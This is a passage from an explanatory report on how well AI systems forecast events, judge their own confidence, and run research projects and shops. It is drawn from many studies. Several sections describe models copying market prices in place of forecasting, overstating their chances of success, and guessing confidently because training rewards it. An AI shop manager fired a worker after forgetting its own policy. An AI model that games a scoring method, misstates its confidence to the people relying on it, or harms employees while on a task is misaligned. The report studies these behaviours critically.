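Trading profits are also hard to interpret. A founder of the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, which is about 16 doublings. If a million people each staked everything on 16 fair coin tosses in a row, about 15 of them would do at least as well. Kalshi and its rival Polymarket have millions of users, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The founder's forecasts may well be good, but his profit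 can't show how good they are, because it attracted attention for being the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

### An old human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that ForecastBench compares constantly improving AI systems with people who answered once, two years earlier. Those people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and frequent updating were associated with greater accuracy in the tournaments that identified superforecasters. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the forecasters had to answer many questions in little time. About eight people answered each question, compared with at least 16 in the company's usual work. AI developers now also know what kinds of dataset question to expect.

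Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the institute accepts the main point. It listed the age of the human forecasts among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. That would update the human baseline, but people would still be at a disadvantage if they worked alone again.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 results noted that the comparison was between a single model and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. This favours the humans, because the group's median is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. It matters less for the newer AI systems, because they also combine several forecasts.

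### Copied market prices

ForecastBench's prompts for market questions can include the market's price from about ten days earlier. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied this price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and half were within 0.5 percentage points of the price given. Market prices are fairly accurate, so a model can score well by copying them, without any forecasting skill.

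Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what pure copying would score. ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. These are the figures for market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own plain models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
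| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the live price | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The plain models hardly beat someone who always says 50% when they weren't given the market price, and even when they were, they did worse than if they had copied it exactly. But copying can't explain Cassi's score, which is more than four points above even that of the live price. Cassi's system does use prices, since it reviews any forecast that differs a lot from the market. In the January results, this review improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01, equal to about seven months of progress at the earlier rate. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

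Another objection is that, with so many AI systems entered, one was bound to do well by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that superforecasters raised this objection. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price and found that 442 were clearly worse. After allowing for the number of tests, none was clearly better, and only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

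Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system should be treated separately because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters, since the institute designed the benchmark around them. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it had already come top on many of the same questions, which may have been partly luck. New questions would be a better test.

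The institute had itself reported the copying. It told Dominus that entrants to the main leaderboard should be judged against the live price because they can use tools. It also considers market questions a better test of judgement than dataset questions, because they often concern one-off events.

The Financial Times tested whether an AI system could improve on the market when forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system only matched the market, and its explanation for one meeting was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. It gives the example of September 2025, when superforecasters were certain of a cut and the market probability was a little over 90%. Their Brier score was less than 0.01 better than the market's, so it would take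 many such decisions to establish an advantage.

### Growth that suddenly reverses

Most of these results come from yes-or-no questions. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for whole probability distributions and found that more capable models did worse, a pattern called inverse scaling.

The researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which daily infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. They gave models 60 steps of the growth as unlabelled numbers and asked for forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. Each forecast consisted of five values, including those that the model gave the outcome a 10% and a 90% chance of falling below. Across 27 models, the more capable ones tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. The correlation was +0.61 for comparison series that rose by steady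 amounts and then dropped in the same way, so sudden drops alone didn't cause the negative correlation.

Assuming that exponential growth will continue leads to a large error if it stops. If infections double every 20 steps, they will be about 1,450 times as high after 210 steps. A weaker model that predicts a steady rise will be far too low if growth continues, but much closer if it stops. The more capable models identified the exponential pattern and raised their upper estimates accordingly, but hardly changed their lower ones.

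### Why Brier scores missed it

Merrill and colleagues scored the distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Imagine asking, for every possible number z, whether the outcome will be z or less. The forecast gives a probability F(z) for each of these questions, and CRPS adds up the squared errors:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

where y is what happened and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. A Brier score covers just one of these questions, so it ignores how far a forecast spreads beyond that threshold.

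Suppose two models forecast the number of infections, and the true number is 100. The Brier score measures how accurately each model forecast whether there would be more than 500.

| | Forecast | Brier score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% chance of 100, 50% chance of 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 × 900 = 225 |
| Model B | 60% chance of 100, 40% chance of 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 × 9,900 = 1,584 |

Model B gets the better Brier score because it gave a lower probability of more than 500 infections. But its CRPS is seven times as bad, because it gave a large probability to a number of infections 100 times too high. That error could lead a hospital to buy beds for 10,000 patients, far more than it needs.

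The same reversal appeared in the Freeciv games. On quantities that often fell, such as a civilisation's treasury, the same longest-range forecasts gave a correlation between capability and accuracy of +0.50 by Brier score and −0.50 by CRPS. Across all quantities, the correlation by CRPS fell from +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to −0.42 for those 210 turns ahead. Lee and colleagues describe only 11 game worlds, so the results may partly reflect what happened in a few of them.

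### Real epidemics, prices and houses

Merrill and colleagues then gave the models real data, again as unlabelled numbers.

| Series | Rank correlation between capability and accuracy (CRPS) |
|---|---|
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| American house prices, from the end of 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 periods of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Measles in American states, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
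| Influenza in American regions | +0.14 |

The researchers chose the Covid, housing and hyperinflation series because they knew the trend had reversed, and every simulated epidemic reversed too. A model that allowed for continued growth was bound to look bad on these, even if growth often continues in similar cases. Measles is a fairer test, because the researchers used every season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate data, whether severe or mild. The correlation was weaker for measles, with a margin of error from −0.69 to −0.03. Influenza rarely grows as explosively, and the more capable models did no worse on it.

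Giving the models context often helped. When the researchers told them that the measles figures described a communicable disease, the correlation at 20 weeks shrank from −0.50 to −0.08 among the models they could compare. Naming the country and start date changed the Covid correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Someone who uses a model to forecast an epidemic will normally tell it what the numbers describe, so the failure may be less common in practice than in these tests.

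Naming the series made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts, though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions about it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise Brazilian prices but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

Models differ in many ways besides capability, so the researchers also compared versions of one model, Llama 3.1. The larger version did worse than the smaller one at forecasting epidemics that reversed. Versions with further training to follow instructions also did worse than those without it. The two effects compounded each other.

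These were plain models without search tools, and in most of the tests the researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. More reasoning may not fix the mistake, since the effect in the Freeciv games was slightly stronger among models that reasoned at length. Nobody has yet shown whether systems such as Cassi's make the same mistake. ForecastBench couldn't have been used to detect it, because all its questions were yes-or-no. The institute planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026.

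### Scientific advances

More capable models have also improved unevenly at forecasting science. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned 4,760 recent advances into questions and tested six models, each on advances that came after its training data ended.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four methods will work? | 53% right | 79% right |
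| Will this result appear by a given date? | 52% right | 49% right |

GPT-5.4 was much better at picking the method, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. But neither model was much better than a coin toss at predicting whether a result would appear, and always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

These yes-or-no questions were very specific, which may explain part of the failure. The researchers made many of them by altering a real finding, for example by asking whether a drug would work without an effect it turned out to have. A scientist could understand the field well and still not know which version a future paper would report.

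All six models also predicted that advances would come later than they did. The typical error ranged from four months to more than two years. Some of this could come from the choice of questions, because the set included only advances that had happened by March 2026. Even a model whose dates were right on average across all the advances scientists are working on would tend to predict dates that were too late for this set, because the set leaves out the advances that are taking longer than the model predicted.

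People did better than GPT-4o when both had the same background material. On yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI research, people answered 73% correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly. Many of the advances were already public, though, so some people may have been remembering them without realising it. The comparison also left out newer models.

### New ventures

The best AI model beat the human participants in a contest to predict which new ventures would raise the most money. In a 2026 preprint, Felipe Csaszar and colleagues had models and people rank 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The ranking by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the final results. The rankings by experienced managers and three investors with MBAs had correlations of between 0.04 and 0.45.

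With only 30 projects, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 0.87, rather than the measured 0.74. Picking the best of several models after seeing the results also favours one that got lucky. And raising money on Kickstarter depends on appealing to the public, which is different from building a company that lasts.

Combining human and AI judgement did not beat the best model alone. This is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose that the best human ranking and the best model's ranking have unrelated errors. They will still correlate with each other at 0.74 × 0.45, or 0.33, because both partly track the truth. The simple average of the two then has a correlation with the outcome of

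(0.74 + 0.45) / √(2 + 2 × 0.33) = 0.73

which is slightly worse than the model's own 0.74. Even the best possible weights would raise it only to 0.77, and nobody knows those weights in advance. People are more likely to improve on a model when they are about as accurate as it is, or know something it can't find out.

### Will AI outperform trained people?

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that much of the future is unpredictable for anyone, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted.

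Metaculus runs the most direct test so far, comparing AI systems with a team of professional forecasters on new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) gives the AI team's score per question against the professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
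| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities each side gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the AI team gave that outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.3 means it gave almost the same probability. The summer gap could easily be due to chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

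The prediction has held up so far, because AI systems have matched trained people but not clearly beaten them. The Metaculus Cup counts against it only slightly, since the entrants weren't teams of trained forecasters. But AI systems have closed a large gap in about a year, and these results don't show whether they are levelling off near the limit of what anyone can predict or are about to pass the best people. Plain models may take a little longer. In February 2026 Metaculus projected that they would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

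AI systems have also been tested less on some of the questions that matter most to governments. Astral Codex Ten reports that, about a year before its November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters. Nobody can yet score forecasts that look decades ahead.

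AI systems could replace many human forecasters without becoming more accurate, because they are faster and cheaper. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes.

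## Do more capable AI systems know when they are wrong?

More capable AI models are usually better at judging whether their answers to questions are right, though there are many exceptions. They are much worse at judging whether they have completed a longer task, such as fixing a fault in a large program. In one 2026 experiment, three leading models overestimated how likely their fixes were to work by more than a factor of two.

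### What counts as a model's confidence

A language model writes one piece of text at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and calculates a probability for every piece that could come next. Researchers can use these probabilities to measure its confidence. Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question gives 45% to "A", 15% to "B", 10% each to "C" and "D", and 20% to other words. The four options add up to 80%, so its confidence in A is 45/80, or 56%. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use this method for questions with fixed options. For other questions, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

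Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, including those from the many companies that don't reveal their models' internal probabilities. But the stated percentage is text the model has learned to write, and it may not match the internal probabilities.

A model's confidence in one answer is also different from its chance of answering the question correctly. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. If it succeeds seven times in ten, the best forecast before it answers is 70%. Once it has answered, a good judge of that answer would move towards 100% or 0%. Someone who says 70% every time is exactly right about the model's ability, but has an average Brier score of 0.21 on the individual answers (counting one of the score's two terms). *On Calibration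 of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score for forecasting ability and the score for judging individual answers always differ by p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. A person needs the forecast of ability to decide whether to give a model a job, and then a judgement of each answer to decide whether to use it.

### How sure models are of their answers

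*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions were split equally between spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known texts, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The Brier scores in the table count one term, and lower is better.

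| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Guessing at random and saying 25% | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro got the most answers right (82.7%), but Claude Opus 4.6 was reported to be the best calibrated. Their Brier scores are the same to three decimal places, but a Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so Claude must have made up for its extra wrong answers with better-judged confidence.

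Within each generation, larger models scored better than smaller ones. The paper also cites Flash-Lite, which did worse than older Gemini models, as evidence that newer models weren't always better, but Flash-Lite is a small model, so this comparison mixes up age and size. Five of the 15 models scored worse than someone who guesses at random and says so.

The difficulty of the questions also affects how well calibrated models are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate.

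Each question in LifeEval, one of the six sets, gave a model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The model estimated the person's age at death and gave the probability that the estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables provided the real probability. When the estimate had to be within a year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. On the easiest questions, the models were underconfident, as people tend to be.

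Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, did much better on LifeEval than ordinary chat models.

| | Average confidence | Real probability | Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.17 |
| Chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.73 |

The last column shows how many percentage points a model's overconfidence rises for each point that harder questions lower its chance of being right. A model that gives 80% confidence on every question would have a figure of 1. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, had a figure of 0.996, which means its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. Reasoning models may have done well partly because they could recall life tables and calculate the answer, which is a useful skill but a different one from noticing a mistake.

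Good calibration on ordinary questions also may not carry over to questions without a good answer. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 got 82% to 84% right and was slightly underconfident. The researchers then replaced each correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models kept choosing one of the wrong answers with high confidence.

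### Does confidence separate right answers from wrong ones?

Like a human forecaster, a model can be well calibrated on average without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gives an example. Six models read three short exam answers about happiness, written by people aged 17, 28 and 45, and had to match each answer to its writer. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

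| | Correct | Average confidence | Correlation between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.02 |

The correlations also include results from three other versions of the task, in which Lee changed the instructions or the description of where the answers came from. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but it was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

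Lee concludes that stated confidence was uninformative or misleading for five of the six models. That is correct for this task, but Lee chose texts that defy stereotypes, with the youngest writer sounding the most formal. A model that judges age by style will be most confident where the style is most misleading, which would produce a negative correlation between confidence and accuracy. There were also only three texts, so the hundreds of responses mostly repeat the same few judgements, and Lee warns against generalising from them. In larger tests, Michael and colleagues found a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy, and on ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 was right more often when it was more confident.

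Lee's results also suggest that progress depends on the developer. GPT-4o's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 60 percentage points, and the gap was 1 point for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek V4 is also recent, but its gap was 65 points.

### Can a model predict its own success?

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on this question. In the simplest, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. All of them were overconfident, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could solve than for tasks they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

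The researchers then offered each model nine contracts, one after another, each for one programming task. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it declined. Each model could solve about half the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

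Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident after failures and earned much more. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the offers. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and made almost no profit. Every model still overestimated its chances of success at the end. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models despite being more capable than some of them.

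The models that earned more had barely improved at telling which tasks they could do. Their profits rose because they became choosier. Suppose a model can do 50 of 100 tasks, and earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it accepts them all, it earns nothing. If it accepts only the 50 it is most confident about, and can do 32 of those, it earns $14. It could have made the same choice from the start, but it overestimated its chances of success too much to turn work down. Given their estimates, the models' decisions were roughly rational.

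In the last experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software faults, taking up to 70 steps on each, and estimated their chance of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the fault. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

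Newer models are also overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had three models attempt 100 harder software tasks. Another copy of the same model then reviewed each proposed fix and estimated the chance that it worked.

| | Fixes that worked | Average estimate | Working fix rated above a failed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
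| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen working fix got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing would give 50%, so the reviews were close to useless for deciding which fixes to trust. Estimates the models made before anyone had written a fix scored slightly higher (62%, 53% and 64%), though the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing plausible code led the models to give higher estimates.

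Confidence also often fell during the work, but it fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Asking several models didn't help much either. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction about success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were correct.

These results don't show that newer models are worse at predicting their own success. Kaddour's tasks were very hard, which tends to increase overconfidence.

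### Why training might cause false certainty

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames hallucination on the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average if it guesses and none if it says it doesn't know. Developers who train and select models for high scores will get models that guess. These tests also ignore stated confidence, so a model loses no points by sounding certain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training on human ratings can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct.

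This explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence, because a model could guess and still say it was only 20% sure. Xie and colleagues offer a reason why the internal probabilities themselves become too extreme. Models first learn to predict text. Suppose that in a certain kind of case the answer is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A model that gives A a probability of p gets an average score of

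0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p)

which is highest when p is 0.6, so this training produces calibrated probabilities. Later, developers often reward the model for correct answers. If it now answers A with probability p, its expected reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

which is highest when p is 1. The model earns most by always answering A, so repeated training pushes the probability towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

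The reasoning is sound, but Xie and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that reward training does this in practice. They took Qwen3-4B, a small model that its developer had already put through reward training, and trained it further in three ways. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer rated above a wrong one |
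|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 80.6% |
| More reward training | 80.6% | 0.135 | 80.9% |
| Training to prefer better answers over worse ones | 81.3% | 0.117 | 78.5% |
| Training to imitate correct answers | 82.0% | 0.034 | 87.9% |

More reward training slightly reduced the calibration error, because the model got more answers right while remaining very confident. The study did not compare the model before and after its original reward training, so it does not show that reward training caused the overconfidence.

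Rising accuracy can also make larger models look better at detecting their own errors than they are. The 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had a lower calibration error than the 4-billion version (0.116 against 0.163), but it was hardly better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones (81.0% against 80.6%).

Another possible cause is a training method in which a model (the student) learns from a copy of itself (the teacher) that has extra information, such as the solution. As Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Illusion of Certainty*, a teacher that has the solution can justifiably report nearly 100% confidence. The student learns to imitate everything the teacher writes, including the confidence, but won't have the solution when people use the model.

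Zhang and colleagues say this training makes overconfidence worse, but their figures are mixed. On science questions, one version of the training raised the average confidence of a model called Qwen3-8B from 90% to 97%, and its accuracy from 31% to 49%. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore shrank from 59 percentage points to 48, and it shrank in all eight of their comparisons. The harm is clearer in individual answers. On tasks that involved using software tools, the model originally gave the right answer higher confidence in about 40% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. After training, this fell to 8.5%, because the model gave nearly every answer the same confidence, close to 100%. Larger models had the same problem, with average confidence near 100% across Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters.

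### Which remedies work?

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state how confident a model should be before answering, and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. If a right answer earns one point and a model should answer only when it is more than t sure, a wrong answer must lose t/(1 − t) points. Guessing at confidence t then scores zero on average, the same as not answering. At 75%, the penalty is three points. They want this rule in the mainstream tests that developers already compete on, because a separate test of honesty would leave the incentive to guess in place.

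Zhang and colleagues compared their own method with an existing one that uses the Brier score to penalise misplaced confidence in the training reward. In their method, the model attempts each training question several times, and the share of correct attempts replaces the teacher's stated confidence. If the model gets three out of eight right, it learns to state about 38% confidence. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

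| | Science accuracy | Science calibration error | Tool use accuracy | Tool use calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward training | 74.5% | 0.169 | 65.7% | 0.304 |
| Reward training with a Brier penalty | 65.8% | 0.143 | 61.9% | 0.175 |
| Training with a teacher | 80.6% | 0.157 | 66.2% | 0.298 |
| The same, with corrected confidence | 80.3% | 0.141 | 70.9% | 0.133 |

The Brier penalty improved calibration but made the model less accurate. Correcting the teacher's confidence avoided the loss of accuracy, but improved calibration only slightly on science questions. The benefit carried over only partly to a new subject. In a model trained on tool use and tested on chemistry, the correction reduced calibration error from 0.599 to 0.358, which is still very high.

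In Xie's experiment, the model that learned to imitate correct answers became much better calibrated. The researchers trained and tested it on the same seven kinds of task, so it may be less well calibrated on others. Its graded confidence also helped it decide when to look things up. On trivia questions, the researchers let it consult a document whenever its confidence fell below a chosen level. Doing so for 58% of questions gave it 95% of the accuracy improvement it would have got by doing so for all of them. The original model's confidence was nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so changing the level made little difference to how often it looked things up.

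Changing a model's instructions can improve its calibration without retraining. Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing models to look for bugs before estimating whether a fix worked. This reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about twice the cost. GPT lowered its estimates equally for good and bad fixes, so the instruction didn't help to tell them apart. A simple statistical adjustment to GPT's original estimates reduced the error to 0.01, but that doesn't help to find the bad fixes either. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for fixes that failed, which would be an improvement in judgement if a larger sample showed the same result.

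Researchers with access to a model's internal activity may be able to predict whether it will succeed without asking it. Yang and colleagues trained a simple statistical tool, called a probe, to predict from this activity how often a model would solve a given problem. They used the probe to forecast whether Qwen3-8B would solve a maths problem at least once in 16 attempts. The forecasts had an average squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.125 for forecasts based on whether one earlier attempt had been correct.

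## Which of the human causes of failure carry over to AI systems?

AI systems, like people, fail when they get little feedback and when whoever checks their work has the same blind spots. Two other human causes of failure, missing practical knowledge and rewards for sounding sure, carry over less directly. Most of the evidence comes from a few experiments in which AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) ran shops or did research.

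The argument that AI systems will fail as people do needs three premises:

1. Able people fail when they get little feedback, lack practical knowledge, gain by sounding sure, or have nobody to correct them.
2. AI systems work under the same conditions.
3. These conditions mislead any capable learner, even one without pride or a career to protect.

Even the premise about people is only partly supported. Enron and FTX were largely frauds, and the partners at Long-Term Capital Management knew their field well. The evidence that people need good feedback to become experts is stronger. The premises about AI could be true for one cause and false for another, so each cause needs to be tested separately.

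It also helps to separate lack of skill from poor judgement. An agent lacks skill if it can't do something even when told to, and has poor judgement if it can do it but doesn't see that it should.

### Thin feedback

Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check whether the code works. Research plans and business strategies are harder to check. If feedback matters to models as it does to people, agents should be good at writing code but worse at deciding what code is worth writing.

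Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found roughly that in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

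The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help on only a few problems, such as a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

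Most of what went wrong looks like poor judgement, because the agents had better options and didn't take them.

| What the agents could have done | What they did |
|---|---|
| Explore ideas for 42 hours, as one had planned | Settled on a method after 5 hours |
| Spend $3,000 on the model | Spent less than half |
| Start again with a fresh copy that knew nothing of the failed approach | Rarely did so |
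| Rethink the project when AI reviewers found serious flaws | Narrowed their claims and added caveats |

One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in data, failed, and argued that no method of that kind could work. The author who reviewed the paper called this "a huge leap". The unclear writing may have been due to a lack of skill, since the reviewers complained about it even though the researchers had asked the agents for a more readable version. The study's authors disagree about whether the failure to find a new approach was due to poor judgement, lack of creativity or something else.

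A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made many of the same mistakes while working on one of the two questions. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money trying out ideas, so it could not afford to test the best one properly.

Two research questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. No human researcher tried to answer either question in six days, and the original authors had taken months.

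The results also don't show that thin feedback caused the poor judgement. Research takes longer than most programming tasks and has vaguer goals, and either difference might explain the poor judgement. A better test would be to train a model on many graded research decisions and see whether its judgement improved.

Feedback during a task seems to help models less than one might hope. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which leading models played a complex board game and kept notes on what they had learned, but did not improve after 30 attempts. Most people would get better with that much practice. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, some models became choosier after failing, but every model still overestimated its chances.

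### Practical knowledge

Language models are trained on more writing about business than any shopkeeper has read, so having one run a small shop is a good test of whether that training is enough to do the job well. In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for the job.

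The second phase went much better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Newer models ran the shop, with tools that showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also told Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Several things changed at once, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed, but Anthropic counted the checks among the most effective. Claudius could evidently do the checks when told to, so skipping them had been a failure of judgement that a checklist was enough to fix.

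In other mistakes, the model probably had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it. An employee offered to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius was ready to sign until somebody pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The ban is well-known trivia, so Claude had very likely seen it in training. A human novice would have made the same mistake out of ignorance, whereas Claude seems not to have noticed that the law applied.

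Andon Labs has since put an agent called Luna, also based on Claude, in charge of a real shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000 and had two human employees. Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for the weekend rush, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article. By then the shop had lost about $13,000. New shops often lose money, so the loss is weaker evidence of inexperience than the candle orders are.

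In August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. An experienced manager could also forget a rule, but models are especially prone to this because they can work with only a limited amount of text at a time. The research agents also acknowledged rules early and later ignored them. Both exceeded the page limit, which alone would have got their papers rejected.

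### A simulated year in business

A single shop can't show which models are better at business, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and set prices. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end.

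| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

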